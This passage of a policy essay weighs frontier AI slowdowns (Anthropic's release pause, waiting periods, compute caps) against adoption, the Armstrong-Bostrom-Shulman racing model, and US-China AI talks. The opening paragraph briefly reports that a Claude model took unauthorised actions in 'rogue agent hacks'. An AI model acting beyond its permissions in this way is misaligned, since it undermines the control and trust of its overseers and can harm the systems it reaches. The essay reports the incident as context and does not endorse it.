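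By the time of the November sequel, Anthropic had taken several steps alone. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had delayed its next pretraining run from November to January and was moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment. Earlier that year, it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in July, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

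### What each limit does to adopters

The six-week pretraining delay does not affect current models, as Rojas notes. A hospital that uses Claude will notice the delay only if the next model arrives later as a result.

A development guardrail that pauses a release, by contrast, delays adoption directly, because customers could otherwise have started using the new models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it improved its misuse classifiers, which are programs that screen requests for signs of, for example, a planned cyberattack.

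A pause that delays a new model mainly affects the fastest adopters. A programmer who would have switched on the day of release has to wait the whole length of the pause. But a ministry that needs 16 months to approve a model, when a new one appears every four, already skips most models and may not be affected by the delay.

A release pause can also fail to slow the frontier. If a company withholds a model from customers but uses it for its own research, the company moves ahead while everyone else waits, the reverse of what an adoption-first strategist would want. Anthropic partly avoided this by also limiting its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further.

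The company's 14-day waiting period does the opposite. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The rule does not stop customers from using the model in that time.

A cap on the computing power companies use for AI research might even help adopters, because companies could use the spare chips to serve customers. The AI Futures Project favours such a cap. Amodei said he was open to it but, CyberScoop reports, was more enthusiastic about blocking new models that lack matching safeguards, because that rewards companies for building safer technology. Blocking a finished model also keeps it from customers, so someone who cares mainly about adoption has reason to prefer the cap or a waiting period.

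### How much time the limits buy

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect on dangerous capabilities.

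Both judgements can be right. Amodei was comparing the delay with the gap between companies, while Lifland was asking when dangerous AI would arrive. A company can give up a good part of its lead and hardly change that date.

Waiting periods cause longer delays because they apply to each new model. Amodei suggested that a law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the 60-day wait in the same AI Futures model. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The table gives the forecast delays, with Lifland's medians in the middle columns and Gould and Bostock's results on the right.

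| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (60–90 for the middle columns) | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model already allowed, which is only slightly worse than the new one. All the figures come from one model of how AI progress speeds up, and Lifland warns that they are very uncertain. He also assumed, generously, that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

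None of this comes near the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks laboratories should stop altogether, wrote that the 14-day offer was so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless (Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). In these results, the limits that set adopters back least also gain little time. A country that wants a delay of years has to accept a much larger loss or persuade its rivals to slow down too.

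### What adopters could do with more time

Most organisations have barely begun to use the AI they have, so adopters could keep busy for years without a better model.

A slower frontier would also help slow organisations keep up. The armed force with 16-month approvals, for example, leaves its soldiers with a model that can handle tasks a sixteenth as long as the newest model can. If new models came every eight months instead of every four, the soldiers' model would be two generations behind and could handle tasks a quarter as long. It would be no better in itself, but the soldiers would be at less of a disadvantage against an enemy or criminal who gets the newest model at once.

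Defenders against cyberattacks have the most to gain from a delay. Suppose a new model finds 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and engineers can repair 1,000 a month. If attackers get an equally good model after three months, 7,000 flaws will still be open, compared with 4,000 if it takes them six. Anthropic's pause on general release could give defenders this kind of time, since the company wants to stop criminals from using its models to hack.

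But Anthropic can extend the window only until somebody publishes a comparable open model. For cyber tasks, that has recently taken six or seven months. After that, better classifiers on Claude do not keep the capability from attackers.

Slowing the frontier helps adoption only if people use the extra time. A delay does not supply a hospital with engineers or a ministry with clean data, and the Pentagon missed its July deadline even though plenty of models were available. A slower pace might still encourage some cautious buyers, because a firm has less reason to put off reorganising its work if it doesn't expect a much better model in four months.

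### Next year's tool

The best objection to the claim that a country can slow the frontier with little loss is that even adopters who never use the newest models depend on them, because cheaper models match their abilities within about a year. These adopters would therefore feel the effects later, after the slowdown had ended.

In the two-country example, the country that uses AI more would lose more from a slower frontier. Suppose limits at the frontier delay by six months an improvement that would save another ten percentage points of labour on each task. Country B, where people use AI on 20% of the work, would forgo savings of 2% of its labour for half a year, or 1% of a year's labour. Country A, where people use it on 5% of the work, would forgo 0.25% of a year's labour.

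So the more a country succeeds at adoption, the more it loses by slowing the frontier. This is a problem for the argument that a country should put adoption first and can therefore let the frontier wait. That argument works best for a country that has not yet adopted much.

B could still come out ahead if the pause improved adoption. Its present tool saves 25% of the labour on each task, so using it on another 4% of the country's work for a year would make up the loss. That is a fifth more use than before, a lot to expect from a six-month delay but not absurd for a country whose firms have barely begun to reorganise. If the delay also prevented an accident that would have turned the public against AI, B would gain much more, though nobody can reliably estimate how much.

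### Would customers leave?

American companies could also lose their customers abroad if their progress slowed. Those customers pay partly for models that are a few months ahead of the ones anyone can download. If American laboratories made no progress for six or seven months while Chinese ones continued, that lead would disappear, and many customers would be choosing between similar models at very different prices.

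The loss would probably be uneven. Developers, who care about price, were moving to Chinese models even before American companies slowed down, while people who use free chatbots are less likely to notice a small difference in quality. A government that builds its services around Qwen during an American pause may not switch back to American models when the pause ends, so even a short gap could have lasting effects in countries that are choosing a supplier now.

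Investors did not seem worried by the six-week delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have agreed with the forecasters that such a short delay changes little.

### A model of the race

Whether rivals would slow down depends on what they think they would lose. In their 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this problem.

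Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, since caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

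Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows any team's skill, including its own. If one team cuts its safety *s* by a tiny amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ. Each extra win is worth *e* × *s* to the team, which is the difference between winning and a rival winning, after allowing for disasters. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster by *d* when the team wins, which happens in one race in *n*. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*n* × *e*), or at full safety if that value exceeds 1.

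With two teams, the results look like this:

| Range of skill (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety each team chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Cutting corners rarely changes who wins when teams differ a lot in skill, so they lose little by being careful. If they are closely matched, a small risk can decide the race. Teams are more willing to take that risk when they are hostile to each other or have more rivals. Adding a third team would raise the chance of disaster in the third row from 50% to 67%.

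Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the race is more dangerous when the teams know one another's skill. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, because any more caution would tempt the runner-up to overtake it by cutting safety. This version fits frontier companies better, since they publish test scores and sell their models to one another's engineers. It is also more worrying, because companies that are only a few months apart have small leads.

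Under this formula, believing that adoption matters most could make a slowdown easier. If a country loses little by coming second at the frontier, enmity (*e*) is low. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. With enmity of 0.8 it chooses safety of 0.25, with 0.4 it chooses 0.5, and with 0.2 it can be completely safe. But the leader's caution depends on how tempted the runner-up is, so it doesn't help much if only Washington believes that adoption matters most. Beijing and the laboratories close behind the leader would have to believe it too.

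Chip controls can lengthen the American lead, which leaves more room for safety, but they can also increase enmity. If a new control raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.375. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. That plan works only if the longer lead increases safety more than the extra enmity reduces it.

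The model assumes a single race with a single prize, an assumption that people who put adoption first reject. It also gives the teams no way to sign an agreement and check that the others are keeping it. Embedded evaluators are an attempt to provide that check, at least among American companies.

### Is the American lead long enough?

Even with no agreement, the United States could slow down by up to the length of its lead without falling behind. Amodei puts its lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If the lead is nine months, a 60-to-90-day waiting period that postponed the automation of office work by 3.5 to 5 months would use up between two fifths and just over half of it. The ten-year delay in *Plan A* is more than ten times as long as the lead.

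The loss might be smaller in practice. Chinese laboratories learn from American releases, so a slower American frontier gives them less to copy, and their shortage of computing power limits how quickly they could take advantage of a slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Both support three bills in Congress, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, that would help restrain China in other ways.

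Lifland thinks this is too optimistic. He thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and the American lead is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, since he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

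Some people in China see the same difficulty. Fudan University, in Shanghai, describes a pause proposal that would apply only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and others could verify that they had. The university explains that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met twice in the autumn of 2026, and AI was on the agenda both times. During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, including a round in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

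The White House and Chinese state media used different names for the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a dialogue about "artificial intelligence (AI)" and its risks and benefits. The two countries agreed to exchange views, which is a much smaller commitment than the negotiations over the most powerful systems that the White House's name might suggest.

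They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers far more decisions but is vaguer, since an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds also counts as involved. Neither government has explained how it will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

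The two leaders were further apart on the pace of AI development. Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Xi has less to lose from his position, because China is behind at the frontier and an agreed slowdown would hold back the leading country most. The two sides also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unsettled (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new American curbs on AI chips to test the relationship.

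An incident channel, which Amodei welcomed, could stop a runaway AI agent from setting off a military crisis. But it works after something has gone wrong, and the agreements do not require either country to delay training its next model. A pact to limit the pace of development would need inspectors who could tell whether a laboratory was complying. That is hard when even METR, working inside Anthropic, could not say precisely how fast Anthropic's models were improving.
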